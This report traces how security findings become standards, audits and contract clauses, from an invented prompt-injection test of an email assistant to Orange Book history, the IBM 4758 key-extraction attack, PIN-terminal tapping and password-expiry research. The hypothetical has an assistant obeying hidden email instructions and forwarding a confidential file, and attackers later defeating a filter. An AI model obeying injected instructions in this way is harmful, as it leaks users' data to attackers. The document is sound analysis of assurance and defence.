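# How AI security findings become procurement and compliance requirements

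## From a research result to a requirement: the documents and who writes them

Researchers who study the security of AI systems publish attacks that make a model misread an image, leak its training data or follow instructions from an unauthorized person. Some of these results later become requirements in government contracts, audit checklists or technical standards. The researchers usually don't write those requirements themselves. Government scientists, standards committees, vendors and auditors write the documents in between, and each rewrites the result for a different reader.

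This report uses four terms throughout. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change how the trained model behaves. Prompt injection is text that a language model treats as an instruction although the system's operator did not intend it to. Red teaming is testing a system by trying to make it fail as an adversary would.

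### One finding in eight documents

In an invented but ordinary example, a university team tests M, one version of a language model that works as an email assistant and can open its user's files. The attacker has narrow access, A, and can send the user an email but cannot see M's standing instructions or internal parameters. The team sends 100 emails, each with a differently worded hidden instruction, and M forwards a confidential file to the attacker 40 times. With only 100 tries, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31 to 50 percent. The finding consists of the measured rate and the conditions of the test. The part of those conditions that describes what the attacker knows, can reach and wants is called the threat model.

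The table shows how the finding might look as it moves from document to document.

| Document | Invented wording | What a reader can still learn about A and M |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | M forwarded the file in 40 of 100 tries by an attacker who could only send email. | Whatever the team recorded |
| Taxonomy | Indirect prompt injection: the attacker plants instructions in content that the model reads. | The general type of A |
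| Framework | The organisation identifies and tracks risks from adversarial input. | Nothing |
| Standard | Developers shall test AI systems for security before release. | Nothing |
| Vendor's page | Stops 95% of prompt injection attacks. | A number without an attacker or a model |
| Buyer's questionnaire | Do you test your product for prompt injection? Attach evidence. | Whatever the seller attaches |
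| Auditor's worksheet | Confirm that a red-teaming procedure exists and that management has approved it. | That a procedure exists |
| Contract clause | The contractor shall maintain safeguards against prompt injection. | The name of the product |

A taxonomy is a sorted list of attacks, read mostly by people who write further guidance. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, produced the main American one for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government science agency. They sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In their scheme the emails count as indirect prompt injection, and the attacker has "resource control", or control over something the model reads while it works. This describes A fairly, but it leaves out M and the 40 because the scheme sorts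 attacks and does not rate products. The taxonomy has no force of law, and Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should accept.

A framework is also voluntary, but it is written for managers. It sets out who is responsible for risk, what to record and when to review. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is the best-known example. According to *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), such guidance sets expectations but provides no mechanism for turning evidence into a reproducible security result. That paper offers its own rule system as the remedy, so it has some interest in finding a gap. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the whole field, similarly complains that frameworks have multiplied while organisations and regulators still lack practical ways to verify compliance.

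Standards come from recognised standards bodies and contain requirements that someone can check a product or an organisation against. They too are voluntary by default. The World Trade Organization defines a standard as a document "with which compliance is not mandatory" and reserves the term "technical regulation" for the mandatory kind (reprinted in a handbook from ANSI, the American standards institute, 2022). Within a standard, "shall" marks what a firm must do to claim conformity, and "should" marks advice.

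*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, requires developers to ensure that every model, application and system they release to operators or users has been tested as part of a security assessment. The provision specifies no attacker, number of tries or pass mark, so M could satisfy it despite its 40 recorded failures. The standard only recommends (with "should") that developers use independent testers and share their findings with the companies that install the system, so the company that installs M may never learn of those failures. ETSI has a companion document on how to assess conformance, and a strict assessor could ask for more. The standard's introduction names indirect prompt injection as a reason AI needs special attention, but none of the provisions uses the term.

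A law binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it. Legislators often state general aims and leave the details to standards, which can give a voluntary document legal weight. In the European Union, this happens through harmonised standards, which are European standards that a standards body writes at the Commission's request and that the EU's Official Journal cites. A firm that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Where no such standard exists yet, agencies issue guidance. For example, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, published a guide to conformity assessment under the EU's AI Act that offers practical advice, without legal force, until the harmonised standards arrive.

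The vendor's page adds a new number to the finding. Suppose the vendor builds a filter, runs the 40 successful emails through it and blocks 38. The resulting 95 percent block rate is correct, but the people who wrote those emails did not know about the filter and had no chance to write around it. Vendors also publish coverage tables, which leave out even more detail. Cisco (2025), in a report on its own AI security framework, rated NIST's taxonomy "Partial" for AI security and its own framework "Yes", though it also gave a "Yes" to two outside schemes. One of the taxonomy's authors, Hyrum Anderson, works at Cisco. A buyer cannot learn what an attacker could do to a particular model from a one-word cell, or from a crosswalk, the table that matches the clauses of one framework to those of another and is often the basis for the phrase "aligned with".

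Purchasing or security staff write the buyer's questionnaire, which has little force until the buyer puts the answers into the contract. The questionnaire is also one of the buyer's few chances to recover the lost information. The buyer could ask which version the testers used, what they let the attacker do, and how many tries succeeded, rather than whether the seller tests for prompt injection. The seller can refuse to answer, and a small buyer may have to accept that.

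An auditor's worksheet governs the auditor's work and affects the audited firm only through the final report or certificate. The *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, tell the auditor to look for procedures and to determine whether technical audits such as red teaming "are formalized". An auditor can do that conscientiously without learning that M forwarded a file. The association's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* come closer to the experiment because they require the auditor to verify results, including the security tests behind them.

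Lawyers and procurement officials write contract clauses, which bind the parties that sign. A clause can also bind subcontractors through a flowdown, a term that the main contractor must pass on to them. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, finished a clause for large language models in October 2026. It covers the protection of government data rather than any one attack. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the contractor must notify the government of a material violation within 72 hours and demonstrate compliance through flowdowns, attestations from subcontractors and records of its own diligence. Unlike this compliance paperwork, a notification can provide new facts about a particular system after a failure.

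### Who vouches for the claim

Each of these documents leaves open who checks compliance. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines the standard terms in *Conformity assessment* (2020). Attestation means issuing a statement, based on a decision, that an object has fulfilled stated requirements. It is called a declaration when the supplier does this for its own product, and a certification when a body independent of both supplier and user does it. In accreditation, an authoritative body attests that a certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent. ISO has no special term for an attestation by the buyer.

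If M's developer hires a consultant to red-team M and controls the consultant's work, ISO still counts that as a first-party activity. When a subcontractor under the GSA clause attests to its own compliance, ISO would call the result a declaration. In contracts and accountancy, "attestation" is used more loosely to mean a statement, by an organisation or its accountant, that described controls (individual safeguards, such as access logging) exist or work. The accountants' SOC 2 report is the familiar example.

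Every attestation also has a scope. The IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), an explainer by what was then the international forum of accreditation bodies, gives the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 as an example of certification for a management system. M's developer could legitimately hold that certificate while M kept forwarding files, because the certificate covers how the company manages security, not how one model responds to one kind of email. ISO adds that an attestation by itself provides no contractual or other legal guarantee, so a buyer who wants a remedy has to get it from the contract or the law.

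### Five changes of meaning

The most common damage is probably the *lost condition*, in which a limit or assumption of the finding disappears. For example, "M forwarded the file in 40 of 100 tries" becomes "prompt injection works 40 percent of the time", which omits that the rate was per email. If each email has an independent 40 percent chance of working, an attacker who sends ten will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or about 99.4 percent. Real tries are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true figure may be lower, but a reader who doesn't know that the rate is per email can't calculate it. The 40 percent figure can also overstate the risk, as it does for an assistant that has no access to files and so can't forward one.

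A *widened claim* applies a result to more than was tested. The vendor's 95 percent is an example, because it was measured on 40 old emails but is presented as a result about prompt injection attacks in general. A claim can also widen over time, as when M's developer replaces M with a new version but keeps the old test report on its website. ETSI advises developers to treat a major update as a new version and test it again, but the wording is "should", which arguably leaves them free to keep relying on the old result.

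Wording can also become more or less binding as it moves between documents, which is a *change of force*. The university team remarks at the end of its paper that developers might consider screening incoming mail. A framework repeats this as good practice, and a clause then provides that the contractor shall screen incoming mail, though nobody has run another experiment. The reverse happens when a "shall" in a standard becomes "is this on your roadmap?" in a questionnaire. ETSI's definition of end-users still refers to expectations in "the voluntary Code", apparently left over from a less binding version, although the document's provisions are now mostly "shall".

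*Proxy evidence* is easy to collect, and an assessor accepts it in place of evidence that the safeguard works. For M, that would be a signed red-teaming policy, a calendar entry for the annual test, or a slide from staff training. All of these can be genuine even if the 40 does not change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, connects the problem to Goodhart's law, the tendency of people to work on a measure and neglect what it stood for once it becomes a compliance target. Policy documents are especially prone to this because a firm can write one in an afternoon.

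An *outdated rule* stays in force after researchers have revised the finding behind it. Suppose that a year later the team repeats its experiment with attackers who know about the filter, and they get past it in 60 of 100 tries. The clause still requires the filter, the contractor still pays for it, and the auditor still checks that it is there. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a mismatch of pace, in which traditional standards take years to update while AI capabilities change within months. Smaller examples are easy to find in reference lists. ETSI's standard of December 2025 cites the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, which NIST had replaced that March. AESIA's guide lists the 2004 edition of ISO's vocabulary as currently applicable, although ISO replaced it in 2020 and confirmed the newer edition in 2025. Unlike an old filter requirement, neither outdated reference changes what a firm has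 to do.

### What translation adds

The clause is vaguer than the paper, but M's developer doesn't have to act on the paper, and a hospital or town council that wants to buy an email assistant has no laboratory in which to repeat the 100 tries. The buyer needs a rule that a purchasing officer can apply. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) describes procurement as "the first line of defense for responsible AI in the public sector", but procurement can do that only if the supplier has to accept the buyer's terms.

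Turning a research finding into a requirement adds information that the experiment did not contain. A taxonomy gives the attack a common name, so security teams know they are discussing the same problem. ETSI's standard assigns separate duties to the developers who build a system, the operators who install it and the custodians who control its data, whereas the university team had no reason to ask who should make the repair. The GSA clause adds a deadline and, as Wiley notes, takes precedence over a vendor's conflicting terms of service. An early draft of the GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) also included the instruction that a contracting officer "must insert" the clause when buying AI, which takes the decision away from officials who may know little about the subject.

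*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers some evidence of what happens without shared rules. The researchers piloted an assurance framework and interviewed experts and project staff. In some organisations, individual team leads set the standards for each project. Others had organisation-wide standards but kept them internal, and when asked about other end-to-end frameworks, most experts pointed to private ones. The researchers concluded that an outside framework like theirs was necessary. The study was small and they had an interest in that conclusion, but their observation that organisations rely on their own standards is credible. This is a problem for procurement, because a buyer cannot compare two suppliers who each pass a private test of their own design.

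Deciding how much of A and M a rule should keep is harder than it looks. CEN's *European Standards and conformity assessment*, from one of the European standards organisations, distinguishes detailed requirements, such as "2 m ± 5 cm", from general ones, such as "safe". A detailed rule for M might allow at most 5 successes in 100 tries by an attacker who can only send email. An inspector could check that, and it would preserve nearly all of the finding. But it would give no protection against an attacker who hides the instruction in a calendar invitation, and it would need rewriting whenever researchers found a more effective attack. ETSI's general provision requires developers and operators to ensure that systems are designed to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". This covers the calendar invitation and will become outdated more slowly, but on its own it does not settle whether M, which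 resisted 60 of the 100 emails, complies.

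## Government evaluation of computers, 1970–2012

The US Department of Defense faced a similar choice between precise and general rules in the late 1960s, when it began to buy computers that many people could use at once. Until then, agencies had kept their computers in locked vaults and run jobs in batches. On a shared machine, someone without a security clearance might sit at one terminal while an analyst read secret files at another, and the Department had no agreed way to judge whether the machine would keep the uncleared user from reading those files.

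### The Ware Report's three checks

In 1967 the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, formed a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation. Its findings appeared as the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), usually known as the Ware Report. The task force concluded that the technology of the day could protect a closed system, in which every user held a clearance and worked at a guarded terminal, but not an open system with uncleared users and unprotected lines. Software safeguards alone would not be enough for either, because security also depended on hardware, staff, locked doors and office procedure.

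The task force therefore recommended three kinds of certification. Design certification establishes that the safeguards built into a system work as intended and are together good enough to protect classified information. In installation certification, inspectors check on site that the safeguards are present and running, and examine the communication lines, the operating procedures and the organisation in charge. Recertification happens at intervals during the system's life and after a malfunction, repair or modification.

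Expert technical staff would check the system on behalf of the "Responsible Authority", the head of the department or agency responsible for it. That authority would therefore bear the consequences of a careless check. The task force wanted outsiders to carry out some of the tests and, for sensitive systems, to attempt some break-ins without warning.

The task force was wary of systems in which only some parts were certified. It doubted that tests could show that the boundary around an uncertified part would hold, and it advised more caution for more sensitive information. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, of Cambridge, returned to these recommendations in *How Certification Systems Fail* (2012) and classed the Orange Book and its two best-known successors as design certification only.

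### Graded classes for purchasing officers

The Air Force paid for much of the early research that followed. In 1972 a panel that included the consultant James Anderson proposed that a secure computer should contain a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every attempt to reach information, protects itself from tampering, and is small enough to analyse completely. Researchers at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that advised the Air Force, and at Case Western Reserve University then built mathematical models of the rules such a mechanism should enforce. In these models a person needs sufficient clearance to read a labelled file, and the system prevents highly classified information from reaching uncleared users. These controls are called mandatory because they apply whatever the users want, unlike discretionary controls, which let users decide who else may read their files.

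By the late 1970s the US Department of Defense had paid for several prototypes but had few secure systems in daily use. According to Lipner, in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Pentagon official Steve Walker then drove a change of strategy. The Department would publish criteria and evaluate commercial products instead of relying on specially built secure computers. In 1981 it opened a centre for this work, later called the National Computer Security Center (NCSC), inside the National Security Agency. The centre evaluated products for free and put the successful ones on an Evaluated Products List.

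The centre's staff disagreed about what form the criteria should take. Schaefer, who became chief scientist in 1982, recalls the argument in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* One proposal from MITRE would have let developers choose suitable requirements from a menu, since some systems, such as those without remote users, might not need every safeguard. Roger Schell, the deputy director, had long experience of military procurement. He argued that purchasing officers needed a short, ordered scale because they knew how to specify a purchase but not how to compare technical designs. Schell won, and a colleague modelled the labels on bond ratings.

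The US Department of Defense's Computer Security Center published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* in August 1983. The Department reissued the "Orange Book", named for the colour of its cover, as a formal standard in December 1985. One of the three aims in its preface is to provide "a basis for specifying security requirements in acquisition specifications". People who commented on the drafts had asked the centre to make each security class self-contained so that an agency could copy its requirements into a purchase specification. The centre also produced a procurement guide, with a table showing the minimum class an agency should buy for different ways of operating a system.

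| Class | Main demand | Example in the 1982 draft |
|---|---|---|
| D | None; the product failed to reach a higher class | None |
| C1 | Users identify themselves and can restrict access to their data | Unix |
| C2 | The system also records security events and ties them to individuals | RACF and ACF2, add-ons for IBM mainframes |
| B1 | Data carry labels, and mandatory controls cover a defined part of the system | GCOS, a retrofitted mainframe system |
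| B2 | Mandatory controls cover everything outside the protected core, and the developer deals with hidden channels for leaking data | Multics, a time-sharing system |
| B3 | The developer isolates the security code and shows that it meets the reference monitor's requirements | A redesigned Multics that nobody finished |
| A1 | The functions are those of B3, with a mathematically verified design | SCOMP, a Honeywell system, and others |

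Each class combined functions, such as access control, with assurance, the evaluator's confidence that those functions worked. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) illustrates the difference with two painted picnic tables that look identical, although only one is made of treated timber. Evaluators could not test a whole operating system exhaustively, so they relied on signs of careful work as proxy evidence. *Computers at Risk* notes that a product from cleared developers in a guarded building, with extensive documentation, would probably earn a higher assurance rating than an identical product without these signs. It also says that the technology of the time left evaluators little choice.

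### Why vendors and buyers gave up

The draft criteria used RACF as their example of a C2 product, but it received a C1 when it was evaluated in 1984. The drafters had misjudged a product they knew well, and two accounts written decades later disagree about why. Lipner, who had reviewed the drafts, remembers the problem as "object reuse", the risk that a new file will contain remnants of a deleted one. Schaefer, who presented the certificate to IBM, says the company wanted customers to be able to turn off the audit records to improve performance.

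Other vendors soon found it hard to predict how the wording would be interpreted. The requirement for C2 covered access to "named objects", and vendors and evaluators disagreed about whether a channel between two running programs counted as one. In 1988, a contributor to a long-running online forum for such questions defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". The people who had written the requirements were little help because they often disagreed about what they had meant. The centre began to treat its interpretations as case law, and each one took weeks, months or years to settle. Schaefer calls the result "criteria creep" because interpretations always seemed to add requirements. Meanwhile, vendors kept releasing new versions, so the evaluated product was often several maintenance releases behind the one on sale.

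The scale also caused problems in purchasing, which it was meant to simplify. When Multics became the first B2 product on the list, the Air Force tried to specify "B2 or equivalent" in a purchase. A procurement officer rejected this as anticompetitive because no other product could qualify in time. Other agencies asked for A1 when B1 would have been enough, because they wanted the best product available. At least one contract demanded A2, a class that was dropped from the final text because nobody could yet build such a system.

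Many users also read a product's class as a rating for their whole installation. The National Research Council committee described people who said that their system, a mixture of machines and networks from different vendors, needed "to be B1". None of the computers the NCSC had rated by then included network software in the evaluated product, and an owner who connected one to a network formally voided its evaluation, which had practical consequences.

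High-security products found few buyers. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security evaluation in 1990 for lack of a market, and IBM gave its B2 version of the Xenix operating system to a security consultancy that Walker had founded. Lipner counts 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including some repeats of the same product, and only 15 were at B2 or above. Mandatory controls were also awkward to use. A Navy experiment used them in a secure message system that proved almost unusable, and Schaefer could not persuade the centre's director or most of its office chiefs to work with products from its own list.

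Lipner mainly argues that government was too small a market to change how vendors built products, and that neither commercial nor government customers valued the changes the criteria required. Schaefer puts more weight on the evaluations, which were so slow and unpredictable that vendors gave up. Neither is neutral. Schaefer was defending a book he had helped to write, and Lipner went on to lead secure-development work at Microsoft, which sold evaluated products. The two explanations are compatible, since vendors have less reason to put up with unpredictable evaluations when the market is small.

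The history of the lower evaluation classes supports Lipner's emphasis on demand. A 1987 federal policy, known by the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Evaluations then rose to a peak of 17 in 1994, mostly at C2 and B1. The discretionary controls that C2 required are now common, though Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway.

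### Laboratories that the vendor pays

The NCSC evaluated only American vendors' products, which encouraged other countries to write their own criteria. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom combined theirs in 1990 into a draft that rated functions and assurance separately. American firms that also sold in Europe then faced two evaluations of the same product. The Common Criteria, an international scheme agreed in 1999, replaced both systems.

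Under the Common Criteria, a vendor writes a "security target", a statement of what its product should protect and how. The target can refer to a "protection profile", a reusable set of requirements for one type of product, such as a cash machine. A laboratory tests the product against the target, and a national certification body reviews the work and issues a certificate, which other member countries recognise. This approach is close to the menu that Schell had argued against. The National Research Council committee had favoured looser grouping because fixed classes gave no credit for functions outside the scale and led naive users to think that a rating solved their problem. Schaefer still thinks the fixed classes were right, and objects that a "myriad" of profiles leaves even sophisticated buyers unable to compare products. A buyer has to read a certified product's target to learn what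 the laboratory tested.

FIPS 140 is a US standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that stores and uses secret keys. Its highest rating is Level 4. The standard also grew out of research. *Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) reports that the first version, FIPS 140-1, was based on evaluation criteria that Steve Weingart and colleagues proposed in 1990.

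In both schemes a commercial laboratory does the testing, and the vendor chooses and pays it. The government no longer has to do the evaluations itself, which under the Orange Book were free but so slow that they exhausted vendors. Murdoch and colleagues acknowledge good economic reasons for the change, but a vendor has an incentive to choose the laboratory that asks the fewest questions. Both schemes try to control this by licensing the laboratories and having a government body issue the final certificate. The researchers knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, and strict laboratories complained to them about losing business.

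Later results from the Common Criteria were also discouraging. By the late 1990s independent researchers were finding so many flaws in commercial products that, as Lipner recounts, evaluated products evidently withstood attack no better than others. The member countries eventually decided that examining design documents in detail brought no benefit, and they switched to narrower tests of specified functions. In 2014 the US scheme stopped broad evaluations of operating systems, the Orange Book's original purpose, because the security gained did not justify the cost.

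### The IBM 4758

A bank keeps its most valuable keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses the keys without revealing them. The IBM 4758 was the first to reach FIPS 140 Level 4. To open it, an attacker had to get past layers of fine mesh that detected drilling, a solid epoxy filling, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. The evaluation covered the hardware and core software but not the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), the IBM software that banks ran on the device and that set the rules for using keys.

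One of those rules was that no single person should be able to learn the value of a sensitive key. The keys were for triple-DES, which is built from an older cipher, DES. DES has 56-bit keys, and by 2001 an attacker could break one by trying every possibility. Triple-DES encrypts with the left 56-bit half of its key, decrypts with the right half and encrypts again with the left. If the two halves are identical, the decryption cancels the first encryption and the result is ordinary DES. IBM's software still supported DES for compatibility with older systems, so it restricted how DES keys could be used. The device would export a 112-bit key only when encrypted under another 112-bit key.

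Murdoch and colleagues explain how an attacker could obey that rule and still obtain the keys. Mike Bond, one of the three, had published the attack in 2001.

1. The attacker has the device generate two separate DES keys, A and B, and finds the value of each by trying all possible 56-bit keys. This took two days in 2001.
2. The software did not bind the two halves of a triple-DES key to each other, so the attacker joins A and B into a single key, with A on the left and B on the right. The halves differ, and the device accepts the result as a genuine 112-bit key.
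3. The attacker asks the device to export its other 112-bit keys, encrypted under the new one. The rule permits this.
4. The attacker knows A and B, and so can decrypt all the exported keys on an ordinary computer.

If the attacker had to guess both halves together, a full search would take 2⁵⁶ × 2⁵⁶ = 2¹¹² trials, or about 5 × 10³³. Because the attacker can find each half separately, the search takes at most 2⁵⁶ + 2⁵⁶ = 2⁵⁷ trials, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. That is smaller by a factor of 2⁵⁵, or roughly 36 million billion.

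The attack never touched the mesh or the sensors, and the Level 4 rating remained accurate for everything the evaluators had examined. But the rating did not establish that a bank's keys were safe, because their safety depended equally on software outside the evaluation. Murdoch and colleagues connect the failure to the Ware Report's doubts about mixing certified and uncertified parts. They add that certification is expensive and that economic pressure tends to direct it toward whatever is most convenient to certify.

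### The PIN terminals

When British shops adopted chip payment cards, customers began typing their PINs into terminals. The card and the terminal exchanged the PIN and the card details without encryption, and anyone who captured both could make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and withdraw cash abroad. Drimer and colleagues bought two widely used models online, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, for under $20 each.

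The Ingenico had a compartment at the back for optional expansion cards. The team pushed a bent paperclip through a hole in the compartment's wall to reach the data line, and recorded the PIN and card details. On the Dione they drilled a 0.8 mm hole and inserted a 4 cm needle. Neither attack triggered the tamper detection. They repeated the Ingenico attack in a London shop, with the owner's consent, for the BBC programme *Newsnight*, using a journalist's card. Both terminals had passed an evaluation for Visa, whose requirements could be met if, among other options, planting a PIN-stealing device would be detectable, take more than ten hours or cost more than $25,000. In both designs the keys that protected the banks and merchants were fairly secure, but the customer's data were exposed.

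The Ingenico had also passed what the banks' trade association, APACS, called a Common Criteria evaluation. The Cambridge team asked for the report and the name of the laboratory, but APACS refused. It denied that the evaluations were defective and declined to withdraw the terminals, saying that tampering was harder than the team described and that criminals had simpler methods. It also said it knew of no credible evaluation process that published its reports. The UK scheme confirmed that Common Criteria reports were published for certified products.

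A licensed laboratory had evaluated the Ingenico terminal for APACS, but no national certification body had reviewed the work, so the terminal was "Common Criteria evaluated" and not "Common Criteria certified". APACS used the weaker term, but Murdoch and colleagues report that some vendors advertised evaluated terminals as certified. The official website added to the confusion by listing certified products under the heading "List of evaluated products".

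The UK scheme belonged to GCHQ, the intelligence and security agency, and its director objected to a draft of the 2008 research. He said it would mislead readers by linking the two terminals to Common Criteria certification, since neither had gone through it and his office had no knowledge of them. Anyone can use the public criteria to guide a private evaluation, but the result has no automatic standing with anyone except the organisation that paid for it. In a certification, the certification body checks that the laboratory followed the process, that the security target is valid and that the testing was appropriate.

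The director agreed that competition between laboratories could lower standards without outside control, which he said certification bodies exist to provide. The UK body took part in every evaluation that led to a certificate, the national accreditation service regularly audited both the laboratories and the body, and schemes in different countries assessed one another. He saw no evidence that agencies had failed to withdraw licences because they were afraid to act. Withdrawal was a last resort, he said, and its absence could equally mean that gentler methods worked. He also said that the UK was exploring detailed reports of remaining risks in place of simple certificates, described a new European group for payment terminals, and offered to meet the researchers.

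He was right on the main factual point, and the published paper makes the distinction clear. The industry used the scheme's name for the terminals without its oversight, so they are weak evidence about products that went through the whole process. His argument about licences is fair but limited, because a record without withdrawals fits both explanations. But GCHQ objected only to false claims of certification and let anyone describe a device as "Common Criteria evaluated". Drimer and colleagues argued that this let APACS exploit the name for free, and proposed registering it as a trademark. They also wanted certification bodies to pay $10,000 or $100,000, depending on the level of evaluation, to anyone who found a flaw in an evaluated product that the public had to rely on, so that a careless laboratory would cost its regulator money.

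By 2012 Murdoch and colleagues had widened the argument. Without a certification body, nobody could discipline a laboratory, and outsiders could not even learn its name. More fundamentally, the Ware Report had assumed that a single agency ran the system, commissioned the checks and read the results. But responsibility for card payments is divided among banks, card companies, vendors and customers, and customers frequently take the blame for fraud. Banks asked courts to accept certification as evidence against customers who disputed a transaction, and frequently withheld the reports that would have shown its limits.

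They recommended that manufacturers should perhaps not be free to choose the laboratory or the type and level of certification when people other than the system's owner have to rely on the certificate. They also asked for installation checks as rigorous as the design checks, and for recertification whenever criminals became more capable. Certificates for terminals did expire, but by then the vendor had probably stopped selling the model.

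## Password rules, 1985–2025

The Defense Department centre that published the Orange Book also gave advice on passwords, and its recommendation that people change them regularly outlived the Orange Book. In *Department of Defense Password Management Guideline*, Brand and Makey (1985) reasoned that changing a stolen password is the easiest way to recover from the theft, and that users should change their passwords from time to time because a theft may go unnoticed. They recommended a maximum lifetime of one year and left the exact figure to local security managers.

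### The arithmetic of 1985

Their second argument concerned guessing. If L is the lifetime of a password, R the number of guesses an attacker can make per unit of time, and S the number of possible passwords (the "password space"), then the chance P that the attacker finds the password before it expires is

P = (L × R) / S

as long as S is larger than L × R. The formula assumes that every password in the space is equally likely.

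Brand and Makey's example used a real network where an attacker on a slow telephone line could try about 8.5 passwords a minute, or 12,240 a day. They wanted the chance of an attacker guessing a password before it was changed to be about one in a million. They calculated that a password of random letters needed to be nine letters long, whether users changed it every six months or every year.

Nine random letters allow 26⁹, or about 5.4 trillion, passwords. In a year the attacker makes about 4.5 million guesses and has a 1 in 1.2 million chance of success. If users change their passwords every 90 days, the chance falls to 1 in 4.9 million. If they instead add a tenth letter and still change passwords yearly, it falls to about 1 in 32 million. Brand and Makey observed that password lifetime was "not the critical factor" in their example, provided users changed their passwords at least once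 a year.

The US Department of Defense's 1985 Password Management Guideline called for regular password changes and for computers to generate all passwords, because people choose ones that are easy to guess. The system displayed a new random password and the user typed it twice, so a thief who knew the old password learned nothing about the new one. Many organisations later kept the regular changes but let users choose the new passwords, so an old password could help a thief guess its replacement.

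The advice also became more binding. Brand and Makey reserved "should" for their most important guidelines and "recommended" for less critical ones. They "recommended" the one-year limit in the main text, but in an appendix citing that passage, they wrote that lifetimes "should" not exceed a year. The next month, the National Bureau of Standards issued a civilian standard, *Password Usage* (1985). Branstad and Gallegos soon showed auditors how to check conformity with it in *Auditing Password Usage*. A later U.S. Air Force manual listed the 1985 guideline as a set of practices, but system owners had to document and get approval for omitting any of the manual's own criteria.

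### The entropy table

The Bureau later became NIST, which published the first version of its *Electronic Authentication Guideline* in 2004 for federal agencies whose users log in remotely. Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, wrote the appendix on password strength. It measures strength in bits of entropy, the uncertainty in a password's value. A password picked at random from 2ᵏ possibilities has k bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities.

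People do not pick passwords at random, so Burr based his estimates on experiments by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had asked people to guess the next letter in English text. Burr assumed passwords resemble English. He counted 4 bits for the first character, 2 for each of the next seven and 1.5 for each of the twelve after that. A composition rule requiring capitals and non-letters added 6 bits, and a check against a dictionary of common passwords added up to 6. An eight-character password under both rules therefore scored 4 + 14 + 6 + 6 = 30 bits.

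To reach Level 2, the second of NIST's four grades of login security, a system had to keep an attacker's chance of guessing a chosen user's password below 1 in 16,384 (2⁻¹⁴) over the life of the password. For a password with 30 bits of entropy, that allowed 2³⁰ / 2¹⁴ = 2¹⁶, or 65,536, guesses. Burr's example system locked an account for a day after six failed attempts and made users change their passwords every two years, which gave an attacker 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 guesses. An attacker would need about 30 years to make 65,536 guesses at that rate, so by the appendix's arithmetic the two-year change added very little protection.

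Burr acknowledged that NIST had little data on the passwords people choose, because administrators were reluctant to share it, and he called the method a "very rough rule of thumb". He expected users to satisfy a composition rule in the easiest way, with a capital at the start and a symbol at the end, and described its benefit as "probably modest". But the 6 bits assigned to the rule multiply the estimated number of guesses by 64, and readers could copy the 6-bit figure without the warning. Route Fifty's *How strong is your password?* (2005) presented the estimates as "formulas".

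In 2017 Burr, by then retired, told the *Wall Street Journal*, "Much of what I did I now regret" (Reilly 2017, *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong*). He had looked for real data, found none, and was under pressure to finish, according to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*. Alphr's *Much of what I did, I regret* traced most of his advice to a 1980s white paper.

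The appendix did not tell people to change their passwords every 90 days, although both Reilly and Alphr also reported that it did. Burr took the blame for that number, but it appears in neither the appendix nor Brand and Makey's text. The appendix's examples use intervals of two years and ten years, and Brand and Makey's limit was one year.

### Two experiments from 2010

Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested whether a forced change shuts out an intruder who knows the old password. The University of North Carolina, which made its users choose a new password every three months, gave the researchers 51,141 password hashes, the scrambled form in which computers store passwords, from 10,374 closed accounts. After months of cracking, they knew at least one password that the user had later replaced for 7,752 of the accounts.

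They then listed small edits that people make when a password expires, such as changing "tar!heel1" to "tar!heel2". A program learned from four fifths of the accounts which edits to try first. The researchers tested it on the remaining fifth by giving it an old password and having it search for a later one from the same account.

With unlimited guesses, the program broke 41 percent of accounts, taking less than three seconds on average for each. An attacker has unlimited guesses when trying to open a stolen encrypted file. A login page usually allows only a few tries, but even then a shorter list of edits broke 17 percent of accounts with fewer than five guesses on average. Among users who had made such an edit before, the unlimited attack succeeded 63 percent of the time.

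These percentages apply only to accounts with a password that the researchers could crack. If the program had failed on all of the other 2,622 accounts, its overall success rate would have been about 31 percent, still a poor result for a safeguard meant to lock intruders out. The forced change did, however, defeat this program in most accounts. Zhang and colleagues had no comparable accounts without expiry, so they couldn't test the common complaint that regular changes make people choose weaker passwords.

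Stronger passwords did not consistently protect accounts better. When the researchers ranked accounts by NIST's entropy score, the program broke 54 percent of the lowest fifth and 22 percent of the next, but between 40 and 44 percent of each of the top three. The researchers suggested, but did not test, that people who had worked hard on one good password may not have wanted to do it again three months later.

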